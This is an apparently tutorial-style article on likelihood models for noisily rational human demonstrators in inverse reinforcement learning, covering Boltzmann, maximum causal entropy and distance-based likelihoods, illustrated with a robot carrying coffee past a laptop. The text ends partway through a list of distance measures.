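# Likelihood models for noisily rational human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

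## What the likelihood does in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does. It searches for a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Control theorists have studied a version of the inverse problem since the 1960s. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) was the first to treat it in machine learning, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. People seldom behave optimally, so a learner that watches them needs a likelihood, a rule that assigns a probability to each behaviour under each reward function the person might have.

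A machine that infers the reward behind an expert's behaviour can act well in situations where copying the behaviour would fail. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies an expert's turns can fail at the first intersection the expert never visited, whereas one that learns that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. Google Maps used the second approach in the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), who describe it in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

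### A cup of coffee and a laptop

A robot watches a person carry a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. A short route brings the cup close to the laptop, and a wide route is longer. The robot will later carry the cup itself, so it has to infer how much this person cares about clearance compared with path length. Roboticists use versions of this scene with real people. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, had twelve volunteers guide a robot arm holding a mug, and in one task the volunteers were told to keep it away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate an arm carrying a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

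The person here is the demonstrator and the robot is the learner. A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole course of the movement as a sequence of states and actions. Its features are the measured properties that the reward depends on, in this case clearance (the smallest distance between cup and laptop) and length. The reward function weighs the features against each other:

R(ξ; θ) = a × clearance(ξ) − b × length(ξ), with θ = (a, b)

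The robot does not know the two weights in θ. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that using a weighted sum loses no generality, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated.

Suppose only three trajectories are possible. A careful person with θ = (2, 1) will accept up to two extra centimetres of path for each extra centimetre of clearance, while a hurried person with θ = (0.25, 1) will accept up to 0.25 centimetres.

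| Trajectory | Length (cm) | Clearance (cm) | Reward for the careful person | Reward for the hurried person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 10 | −80 | −97.5 |
| Middle | 110 | 30 | −50 | −102.5 |
| Wide | 130 | 50 | −30 | −117.5 |

The careful person does best on the wide trajectory and the hurried person on the direct one. Planning means finding the best trajectory for a given θ, but the robot has to infer θ from the trajectory it observes.

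### Bayes' rule over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator's behaviour as evidence that updates a belief about the reward. Bayes' rule for a single trajectory reads:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, the learner's belief about the weights before it sees any data. P(ξ | θ) is the likelihood. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate rewards θ′ and makes the posterior P(θ | ξ), the updated belief, add up to one.

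In this formula, the prior describes what people tend to want. Only the likelihood connects what a person wants with what that person does, so it must contain every assumption about skill, attention, effort or error. Two learners with the same prior and the same recording can arrive at different posteriors only if their likelihoods differ.

The choice of likelihood can determine whether a robot learns anything from physical corrections. When a person pushes a moving robot arm, the traditional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to its plan once the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) observe in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that this amounts to a uniform likelihood, under which every push is equally probable whatever the person wants. A uniform likelihood cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot learns nothing, however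 often the person pushes. Losey and colleagues instead assume that people push in directions that raise their own reward, which makes each push evidence about θ.

With several trajectories the learner usually multiplies the likelihoods together:

P(ξ₁, …, ξₙ | θ) = P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

That product assumes that, given θ, the probability of each trajectory doesn't depend on what the person did before. Ramachandran and Amir multiply over single actions instead, and justify this by supposing that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout. The assumption fails for someone who spills a little coffee on Monday and therefore takes more care on Tuesday.

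The rest of the method stays the same whichever likelihood is used. Merker and colleagues note that the data can be demonstrations, preferences between two options, corrections or sentences, so long as the learner has a likelihood for that kind of data. Prediction also needs the likelihood, so a bad one makes both inference and prediction less accurate. To forecast the person's next trip, the robot averages P(ξ | θ) over its current belief about θ, which is why Bobu and colleagues treat inference and prediction as two uses of one model of behaviour.

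### A likelihood for people who never slip

The simplest likelihood assumes perfection:

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if R(ξ; θ) ≥ R(ξ′; θ) for every possible trajectory ξ′, and 0 otherwise

As Huang and colleagues describe, a learner using this rule eliminates every candidate reward for which an observed trajectory is not optimal. If all candidates were equally probable at the start, the remaining candidates are still equally probable afterwards.

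Assuming a perfect demonstrator works quickly when the demonstrator really is perfect. A robot that starts with even odds between the careful and the hurried reward needs to see only one trip along the wide trajectory to become certain, correctly, that the person is careful, because that trajectory is optimal under the careful reward but not the hurried one.

If the careful person is distracted by a ringing phone and takes the direct trajectory once, the true reward, θ = (2, 1), gets probability zero because that trajectory is not optimal for it. The direct trajectory is optimal for θ = (0.25, 1), so the robot becomes certain that the person is hurried. Later observations cannot correct the mistake, because a candidate with probability zero stays at zero whatever likelihood multiplies it. If the person goes back to the wide trajectory the next day, the hurried reward also drops to zero, and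 applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. A slip to the middle trajectory would have ruled out both candidates immediately, since it is optimal for neither.

The problem is worse for real movements because trajectories vary continuously, so a one-millimetre tremor is enough to make a path suboptimal. Taken literally, the rule that demonstrations must be exactly optimal would reject the true reward on almost every recording of a human hand.

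With the same person, trips and prior, a learner that leaves room for error recovers from the slip after two further observations. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the learner expects a careful person to go direct on 10% of trips and wide on 70%, and a hurried person to go direct on 80% and wide on 5%. After the trip with the ringing phone, its belief in the careful reward falls from 50% to about 11%. One wide trip raises it to about 64%, and a second raises it to 96%.

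The first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assumed optimal demonstrators. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), the field soon began to assume noisily rational ones, who tend towards high-reward behaviour but make random errors.

### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Even flawless demonstrations do not determine the reward. Suppose the person takes the wide trajectory every day for a year. In this scene, any positive weight on clearance that exceeds the weight on length explains the choice. The weights (2, 1), (1.5, 1) and (20, 1) all fit, as does (4, 2), which is (2, 1) doubled. So does (1, 0), which puts no weight on length.

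If θ = (0, 0), every trajectory earns zero, so every trajectory is optimal and the reward fits any behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues note that this all-zero reward meets the formal condition for explaining an expert but conveys no preference. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. More data of the same sort does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

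As written above, the exact-optimality rule is not quite a probability, because under the all-zero reward it gives each of the three trajectories probability one. Ghosal and colleagues derive a version whose probabilities sum to one, as the limit of a noisy model when the noise vanishes. In that version tied options share the probability equally, so each trajectory has probability one third under the all-zero reward. After ten wide trips, the odds of the all-zero reward against the careful one fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. This is an improvement, but it does not separate (1.5, 1) from (20, 1), because both make the wide trajectory the unique best.

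A less obvious family of equivalent rewards comes from potential-based shaping, which Rawat and Rust set out in general form. This method assigns an arbitrary number to every position on the table. For each step of the cup, it adds to the reward the number at the end of the step minus the number at its start. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving the last number minus the first. All three trajectories share a start and a goal, so they gain the same amount and their order does not change, even though the rewards for individual steps may look very different.

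The robot's choice among these rewards doesn't matter on this table, where they all prescribe the same path, but it can matter on another. Suppose the cup is on a cluttered table, where another 20 cm of clearance adds 60 cm to the path. A robot with weights (1.5, 1) declines the detour, since it would gain 30 and lose 60. A robot with weights (20, 1) takes it, since it would gain 400 and lose 60. Rawat and Rust make the same point about shaping, that rewards no observer could tell apart in one environment can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. This ambiguity is serious because the reason for inferring a reward was to go beyond the recorded situations.

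Ramachandran and Amir respond to this ambiguity by keeping the whole posterior instead of choosing one reward, and by using the prior to express which rewards are plausible. Watching the person in a second environment also helps, as the cluttered table suggests, and so does noise in the person's choices. Cao and colleagues show, as Rawat and Rust report, that if an agent's choices are random in a known way, observing it in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its reward up to a constant. Noise helps because someone who errs more often when little is at stake reveals, through the frequency of the errors, how much better the best trajectory is, while a perfect chooser reveals only which one is best. The learner can infer this difference only if its model of the errors is right.

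### Where error can enter

A learner can reach the wrong conclusion about what a person wants if something goes wrong when the person chooses a trajectory or carries it out, or when the learner observes or interprets it.

An error of choice happens before the cup moves. The person would be happier with the wide trajectory but chooses the direct one out of haste or lack of thought. Merker and colleagues argue that people have limited working memory and so attend to some features at the expense of others. For example, a person teaching a robot to carry a mug may protect the laptop well but give little attention to how close the mug comes to a bystander. This neglect is a systematic bias rather than random noise.

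In an error of execution, a person chooses a trajectory but their hand drifts off it. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, infer people's cost functions from their movements with a model in which the noise depends on the motor signal, so a person can plan well and still miss. Losey and colleagues encounter the same problem when people physically correct a robot. Someone who pushes a robot arm to bring the coffee closer to the table may tilt the cup by accident, and a robot that treats every aspect of the push as intended will learn that the person prefers tilted cups.

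Observation can fail even when the person moved as they wanted. A camera may misplace the cup by several centimetres. Camera error matters less when the person guides the robot's arm, because the robot can read its joint positions directly. The observer may also miss something the person could see, such as a cable across the wide route. Rawat and Rust explain that economists' models of sequential choice build on this possibility by assuming that the person chooses optimally given everything they see, and that the choice looks random only to an observer who sees less.

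The remaining source of error is the learner's own judgement. To use any of these likelihoods, the learner has to judge how good a trajectory is under each candidate reward, and that judgement may be rough. Huang and colleagues study this error by reversing the usual roles, so that a self-driving car demonstrates and a person infers what the car is optimising. The car's trajectories are optimal by construction, but the person cannot always tell an optimal trajectory from a very slightly worse one, and may keep believing in a reward that the evidence strictly rules out.

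These distinctions change what the robot should conclude. Suppose it records the middle trajectory, which is best for neither the careful person nor the hurried one. If the error lay in choosing, and people make large mistakes less often than small ones, the robot should compare how much reward each person would lose. The hurried person would lose 5 and the careful person 20, so the person is more likely to be hurried. The Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward, uses the loss of reward in this way. If the hand slipped or the camera misread, the loss of reward may be irrelevant, and the robot should consider how far the recorded path lies from the intended one. At the laptop, the middle trajectory is 20 cm from both the direct and the wide ones, so the recording is not evidence for either person over the other. Distance likelihoods, which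 fall as a trajectory moves away from the best one, can capture this.

Huang and colleagues show that a standard likelihood for noisy demonstrators has the same mathematical form as one for perfect demonstrators whose observer is poor at comparing rewards. The formula alone therefore does not determine whether the errors are the demonstrator's or the observer's. Testing it as an account of demonstrators would require measuring how people act when their reward is known, while testing it as an account of observers would require showing people optimal behaviour and measuring what they come to believe.

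## Likelihoods built on reward value

The Boltzmann model, the usual likelihood for a noisily rational demonstrator, takes its name from the physicist whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same form:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ; θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(β R(ξ′; θ))

The sum runs over the choice set, the trajectories the learner assumes the person chose from. The normaliser Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow reward. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the formula approaches the rule for perfect demonstrators. A negative β describes someone who favours low-reward options. Learners either fix β in advance or estimate it from data.

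Take three options with rewards 5, 4 and 1.

| Reward | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 1 with all rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |

The odds between two options are exp(β × the difference between their rewards), so only differences in reward matter, and adding 100 to all three rewards changes nothing. Doubling the rewards doubles the differences, and at β = 1 the chance of missing the best option falls from 28% to 12%. Errors therefore become rarer as more is at stake. This is plausible, since someone carrying coffee is probably more careful passing a laptop than a chopping board. The formula also implies, less plausibly, that the odds of choosing an option one unit worse over the best one are the same whether the best is worth 5 or 5,000.

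The similarity between options does not affect their probabilities. The option worth 4 could be a path one millimetre from the best one or a path on the other side of the table, and at β = 1 its probability is 0.27 either way. But a person whose hand slips is far more likely to follow the nearby path. Ignoring similarity also gives each near-copy of a path a full share of probability, which is the problem Bobu and colleagues designed LESS to address.

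In the coffee table example with β = 0.1, the careful person takes the wide trajectory on 88% of trips, the middle one on 12% and the direct one on 0.6%. The hurried person takes the direct trajectory on 57% of trips, the middle one on 35% and the wide one on 8%. Suppose the phone rings and the careful person takes the direct trajectory once. A robot that started with even odds between the two rewards then assigns the careful reward a probability of only 1%, because a careful person loses 50 units of reward on the direct trajectory and a loss that large is very improbable at this β. Three wide trips after that raise the probability to 94%.

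The normaliser affects these updates because it differs between candidate rewards. On the middle trajectory, the exponentials of the two losses (20 for the careful person, 5 for the hurried one) favour the hurried person by a factor of 4.5, but the likelihoods favour them by a factor of only 2.9. This is because the hurried person has other options that are nearly as good as the best, and those options take up some of the probability. A learner that left out the normaliser would overstate the evidence.

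### Three routes to the exponential

Jeon, Milli and Dragan note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use the Boltzmann model. At least three arguments lead to it, each based on a different assumption about the person.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks the wide trajectory four times as often as the middle one when those are the only two, the ratio should still be four to one once a direct trajectory becomes available. Assume also that no option has probability zero. Now choose any option as a yardstick, and define the desirability v of every other option as the odds of its being preferred to the yardstick. Since the odds never change with the choice set, the probabilities must have the form

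P(c | C) = v(c) / Σ v(c′)

where C is the choice set and the sum runs over its members.

Luce's axiom does not specify how desirability v depends on reward. Setting v equal to the reward gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the example, but this fails when rewards are negative, and adding 100 to every reward would make the choice almost random. If the odds depend only on the difference between two rewards, and vary continuously with it, then v must be exp(βR), up to a constant factor, because only exponentials turn differences into ratios in this way. The derivation assumes that a person's odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards, not on what other options are available, but it does not assume any particular mental process behind the choice.

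The second derivation supplies a mechanism. Each option c has its reward R(c) plus a random term ε(c), and the person takes the option with the highest total. The random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. For a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the probability that a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)). The probability that every option's total falls below some value u is then a product of such terms, which simplifies to

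exp(−S exp(−u/σ)), where S = Σ exp(R(c)/σ)

The probability density for option c having a total of exactly u, while all the others lie lower, works out as

(1/σ) × exp(R(c)/σ) × exp(−u/σ) × exp(−S exp(−u/σ))

Only the factor exp(R(c)/σ) depends on c. Integrating over u gives exp(R(c)/σ)/S, which is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/σ.

This derivation assumes that the person always chooses the option that seems best at the time. The noise must be independent across options and have the same scale for each. Independence is doubtful when two trajectories share most of their length, because whatever makes one attractive today probably makes the other attractive too. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and attribute its appeal to the computation it saves. Normally distributed noise yields no such simple formula, though it might seem the more natural choice.

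Jeon and colleagues give a third derivation, which starts from how little the learner knows. They suppose that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε (a fixed number here, unrelated to the random terms above), and that the learner knows nothing else. Of all the distributions over options that meet this condition, they choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The problem is to

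maximise −Σ P(c) log P(c), subject to Σ P(c) R(c) = max R − ε and Σ P(c) = 1

Attach a multiplier β to the condition on reward and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(c) to zero gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β R(c) + λ = 0

so P(c) is proportional to exp(β R(c)). The rationality coefficient is the multiplier on the reward condition, and each value of ε fixes exactly one β. With rewards of 5, 4 and 1, an average loss of 0.32 corresponds to β = 1 and a loss of 1.39 to β = 0.1. Choosing at random loses 1.67 on average. Larger losses need a negative β, up to a loss of 4 for someone who always picks the worst.

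Jeon and colleagues present this person as a satisficer, Herbert Simon's term for someone who accepts any option that is good enough, and they describe satisficing and Boltzmann rationality as equivalent. The equivalence holds only under their definition of satisficing, which fixes the average reward. Someone who accepts anything worth at least 4 would take the options worth 5 and 4 equally often and never the option worth 1, for an average loss of 0.5. The Boltzmann model with the same average loss has β of about 0.67 and gives the options worth 5, 4 and 1 probabilities of 0.63, 0.32 and 0.04. The maximum-entropy argument justifies the Boltzmann model as a cautious default when only the average reward is known. If the threshold were known, there would be no reason to use the model.

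### Whole trajectories or single actions

The Boltzmann model can apply to a whole trajectory or to each action in it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies it to whole trajectories. The reward is a weighted sum of the features along the trajectory, and a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of that sum. The model needs no separate β, since doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

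Ramachandran and Amir had applied it to single actions a year earlier. In their likelihood, the probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q\*(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′; θ))

The Q-value Q\*(s, a; θ) is the total reward from taking action a now and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over the actions available in that state. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities at each step, multiplied by the probability of the environment's responses if those are random. The modelled person may err at any step, but evaluates each action as if they would make no errors afterwards.

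The two forms can give different probabilities even when all the rewards are equal. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three paths from A to B. At A the driver can take path 3, or a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. All three paths earn the same reward, so the whole-trajectory form gives each a probability of one third. In the action form, the driver chooses between two equally good roads at A, then between two equally good branches at the fork, taking each option with probability one half. Path 3 therefore has probability one half, and paths 1 and 2 have one quarter each. The return trip from B to A has different probabilities again, because the forks come in a different order.

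This effect, which researchers on sequence models call label bias, can make a path with lower reward the most probable. Suppose that paths 1 and 2 each earn 0, path 3 earns −0.5, and β = 1. In the action form, the driver takes the road to the fork with probability 0.62, so paths 1 and 2 have probability 0.31 each and path 3 has 0.38. In the whole-trajectory form, paths 1 and 2 have probability 0.38 each and path 3 has 0.23. If drivers were indifferent and took the three paths equally often, a learner using the action form could wrongly conclude that they dislike path 3.

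Whether this counts as a flaw depends on how people choose. A driver who decides at each junction, and judges each option only by its best continuation, would take the three routes 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. The whole-trajectory form suits a driver who compares complete routes, but it has the weakness that a road becomes more probable if it splits into more branches later on, even when the branches barely differ.

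Ziebart and colleagues compared the whole-trajectory and action forms on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road by its type, speed and number of lanes, and each junction by the kind of turn, and tested the fitted models on 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely route under the whole-trajectory form shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, against 77.3% for the action form. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4% for the action form. A model that predicted the fastest route scored 72.4% and 43.1% on the same two measures.

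The advantage in predicting routes is thus small, though statistically significant. The gap is wider in the average log probability of the observed paths, which was −6.85 for whole trajectories and −7.91 for actions. If these are natural logarithms, the observed path was typically almost three times as probable under the whole-trajectory form. Part of this gap may arise because Ziebart and colleagues restricted their model's choice set to reasonably good paths, so it assigned less probability to absurd ones.

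The whole-trajectory form can also run step by step, provided that each action has a different value from Q\*. Working backwards from the destination, with β = 1 and no randomness in the environment, define

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where r(s, a) is the reward for the step and s′ is the state it leads to. V is a "soft" maximum, which counts every continuation instead of only the best. At the fork in the three-path example, two continuations worth 0 give V = log 2, or about 0.69. The road to the fork is therefore worth 0.69 and path 3 is worth 0, so the driver takes the road to the fork with probability two thirds, and each path gets its third. Ziebart and colleagues use a backward pass of this kind to avoid listing every path.

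### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Ramachandran and Amir combine their action-level likelihood with a prior over rewards. They suggest a uniform prior when the learner knows nothing about the rewards, and a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, when most states should have rewards near zero. For tasks in which a few goal states have high reward and the rest have low reward, they suggest a beta prior with peaks at both ends of its range. They also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case, which returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's action in every state.

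Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean reward under the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. A learner can therefore plan for that one reward instead of every reward in the posterior. They estimate the mean by sampling from the posterior with a random walk through the space of rewards.

They tested the method on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the optimum, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither was designed to make errors that follow the Boltzmann formula, yet the inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This suggests that a likelihood that allows for errors can improve on one that doesn't, even if it models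 those errors incorrectly.

Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior with a single constant in front, but the normaliser varies with the reward because its sum over actions contains Q-values that depend on the reward. Without that sum, adding 10 to the reward in every state makes a reward function look better supported by the data, although it changes no choices. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by writing out the sum at each step.

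Bajgar and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for the Q-values. The original method has to solve a planning problem for each reward that the random walk proposes, possibly thousands of times. Their method proposes Q-values instead and works out the reward that would produce them. This takes much less computation, since the reward for an action is just its Q-value minus the discounted value expected from the next state onwards. The learner never has to plan, because the likelihood needs only the Q-values and the prior needs only the reward.

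### Luck and causal entropy

The whole-trajectory form runs into trouble when the environment is random. Ziebart and colleagues handle this case with an approximation that multiplies the exponential of a trajectory's reward by the probability of each chance event along the way:

P(ξ | θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ; θ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(θ)

This formula uses the reward the person actually received, which includes good and bad luck. Suppose the person can carry the cup along a safe route worth 1, or slide it across the table. Sliding gives a reward of 4 half the time, when the cup arrives upright, and −4 the other half, when it spills. Sliding is worth 0 on average, so the safe route is better.

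The formula gives the safe route a weight of e¹, or 2.7. A successful slide has a weight of ½ × e⁴, or 27.3, and a spill has a weight of ½ × e⁻⁴, or 0.009. Dividing each weight by the total gives a 91% probability that the person slides the cup. Only about one slide in 3,000 ends in a spill, even though the actual chance is one in two. The formula makes trajectories with lucky outcomes more probable because they have higher reward, as if the person had chosen the outcome along with the action.

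This distorts inference as well as prediction. If a robot saw a sensible person take the safe route, the true reward would give that choice a probability of only 9%, so the robot would favour a reward that makes sliding less attractive than it really is. Ziebart and colleagues stated that the approximation assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. The approximation did no harm in their Pittsburgh work, where they modelled the road network as deterministic.

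Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the problem by changing what the method maximises. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the person's actions:

H = E[−Σ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. "Causal" means that each action can depend on the states up to that moment but not on later ones. For example, a person deciding whether to slide the cup doesn't yet know whether it will spill. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains the term this way and extends the method to games with very large numbers of players.

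Maximising causal entropy leads to the same backward recursion as before, except that the value of an action now averages over the states that may follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The model averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, so a lucky outcome can no longer dominate. Sliding the cup has a Q-value of ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4) = 0, and the safe route has a Q-value of 1. The person slides the cup with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%, the same as for any other option worse by one unit, and half of the slides end in a spill. In a deterministic environment there is nothing to average over, and the recursion gives the whole-trajectory form again.

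### Learning the weights

To fit θ, a learner can climb the slope of the log likelihood. Write f(ξ) for the vector of features of a trajectory, with the reward as the weighted sum θ · f(ξ). The log likelihood of one trajectory is

log P(ξ | θ) = β θ · f(ξ) − log Z(θ)

The gradient of the first term is β f(ξ). Differentiating the second term gives

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ β f(ξ′) exp(β θ · f(ξ′)) = β Σ P(ξ′ | θ) f(ξ′)

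which is β times the average features of the trajectories that the model predicts. Putting the two together,

∇ log P(ξ | θ) = β × (observed features − expected features)

In the coffee table example, the features are clearance and minus length. Suppose the robot's current estimate is the hurried weights (0.25, 1), with β = 0.1, and the person demonstrates the wide trajectory. Under these weights, the expected clearance is 20 cm and the expected length is 106 cm, whereas the demonstrated trajectory has a clearance of 50 cm and a length of 130 cm. Before multiplication by β, the gradient is about +30 for the clearance weight and −24 for the length weight. The robot therefore raises the clearance weight and lowers the length weight, which moves its estimate towards a more careful reward.

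With several demonstrations, the learner averages the observed features, and gradient ascent stops when the model's expected features equal that average. In a deterministic environment, the log likelihood has no suboptimal local maxima where the ascent could get stuck. However, if every demonstration takes the wide trajectory, the expected features equal the average only when the model gives that trajectory a probability of one, so some weights grow without limit. A prior or a penalty on large weights prevents this.

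Ziebart and colleagues derive the same fitted model by choosing the highest-entropy distribution over paths whose expected features match the observed ones. Jeon and colleagues constrain only the average reward, whereas this method constrains the average of every feature, and the reward weights are the multipliers on those constraints. Matching features is also useful in practice because, if the person's true reward is any weighted sum of these features, a learner whose average features match the person's earns the same average reward, even if it has inferred the wrong weights.

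Feature matching and maximum likelihood can differ when the dynamics are random. Rawat and Rust give the same observed-minus-expected gradient for the causal-entropy model in general, but *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that with a finite set of demonstrations, this gradient is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose the person slides the cup ten times and it arrives upright eight times, three more than expected. Feature matching adjusts the weights to account for the three extra successes. The lucky landings themselves don't change the likelihood of the person's actions, because the person had already chosen to slide. The two objectives differ by a correction for luck, which at each step equals the value of the state reached minus the value expected beforehand. This correction averages out to zero as the data grow.

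Maximum likelihood thus avoids attributing the effects of luck to preference, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that in random environments this correction can create extra peaks in the likelihood, whereas the feature-matching objective keeps a single optimum value that a learner can reach by steady improvement. They also prove that, for rewards linear in the features, the squared error in the weights under feature matching shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error is measured along the directions that can be identified from the data, so the result does not remove the ambiguity between rewards that explain behaviour equally well.

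### The same model in economics

Economists derived the causal-entropy equations by assuming Gumbel noise. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people making a series of choices with lasting consequences, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust describe one such study in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then used them to predict that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, increase tax revenue and cut emissions.

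In these models a person at each step sees a fresh random term for every action, hidden from the observer, and takes the action with the highest sum of Q-value and random term. The person also plans ahead knowing that new terms will arrive at every later step. When the terms are Gumbel draws with scale σ and an average of zero, the expected value of being able to choose in state s is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

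This is the soft maximum from the causal-entropy recursion, with β = 1/σ. The action probabilities also match. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice are mathematically equivalent, provided that the random terms are added to the reward, follow the Gumbel distribution and carry over from one step to the next only through the state. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood falls outside the equivalence because its Q-values do not account for noise at later steps.

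The equivalence lets each field use the other's methods. Since the 1990s, for example, economists have estimated differences in value from the frequencies of choices, without solving the planning problem again for every candidate reward. They can do this because the logarithm of the odds between two actions, multiplied by σ, equals the difference between their Q-values. If σ = 1 and people in some state choose one action 72% of the time and another 27% of the time, the first is worth about 1 more than the second.

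The noise means different things in the two fields. In the economists' model, the person in the opening example picks the option worth 1 when its random term is high enough. At β = 1 this happens about 1.3% of the time, and the random term then averages 4.3, for a total of 5.3. The total also averages 5.3 when the person picks the option worth 5, so the two choices are equally good for the person on average. If the noise is instead error, picking the option worth 1 gives the person 4 units less reward than picking the option worth 5.

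A robot that is going to carry the coffee itself should behave differently under the two readings. If the careful person took the direct trajectory by mistake when the phone rang, the robot should use the inferred reward and go wide even when a phone is ringing. If the person went direct because answering the call was worth the risk to the laptop, the robot's reward function lacks a feature, and going wide would be wrong. Choice frequencies that fit the Boltzmann formula are compatible with both readings, so the robot would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the person goes direct every time the phone rings or regrets having done so.

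## Likelihoods built on distance from the best trajectory

If someone bumps the careful person's elbow and the cup swings 20 cm towards the laptop, the size of the swing depends on the bump, not on how much the swing reduces the reward. The Boltzmann model would still base the swing's probability on that reduction. A distance likelihood instead depends on how far the observed trajectory is from the best one.

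For each candidate θ, the learner plans the best trajectory ξ\*(θ), the one with the highest reward R(ξ; θ), and measures the distance d between it and the observed trajectory ξ. It then turns the distance into a probability. Huang and colleagues set out two rules for doing so:

Cut-off: P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Exponential: P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λd)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The tolerance τ is the largest deviation the cut-off rule allows, and λ sets how fast the probability falls with distance under the exponential rule.

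The direct and wide trajectories are 40 cm apart beside the laptop. Suppose the careful person takes the direct one once. A cut-off of 25 cm permanently rules out the careful reward, as the rule for perfect demonstrators did. The exponential rule with λ = 0.05 per cm multiplies the odds of the careful reward by exp(−2), which lowers the robot's belief in it from 50% to 12%. A single wide trip then restores the belief to 50%, because distance is symmetrical. The losses of reward are not symmetrical, since the careful person loses 50 by going direct, while the hurried person loses only 20 by going wide.

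Huang and colleagues, whose learners are people watching a self-driving car, combine the two rules with three measures of d:

- The reward gap is R(ξ\*(θ); θ) − R(ξ; θ). It suits a learner who has trouble telling nearly equal rewards apart.
- The mean Euclidean distance is (1/T) Σ ‖s\*ₜ − sₜ‖, the straight-line distance between the two trajectories' states at each moment, averaged over T moments. It suits a learner who confuses trajectories that look alike.
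- The strategy measure is zero if both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car, and infinite if they follow different ones. It suits a learner who notices only the kind of manoeuvre.

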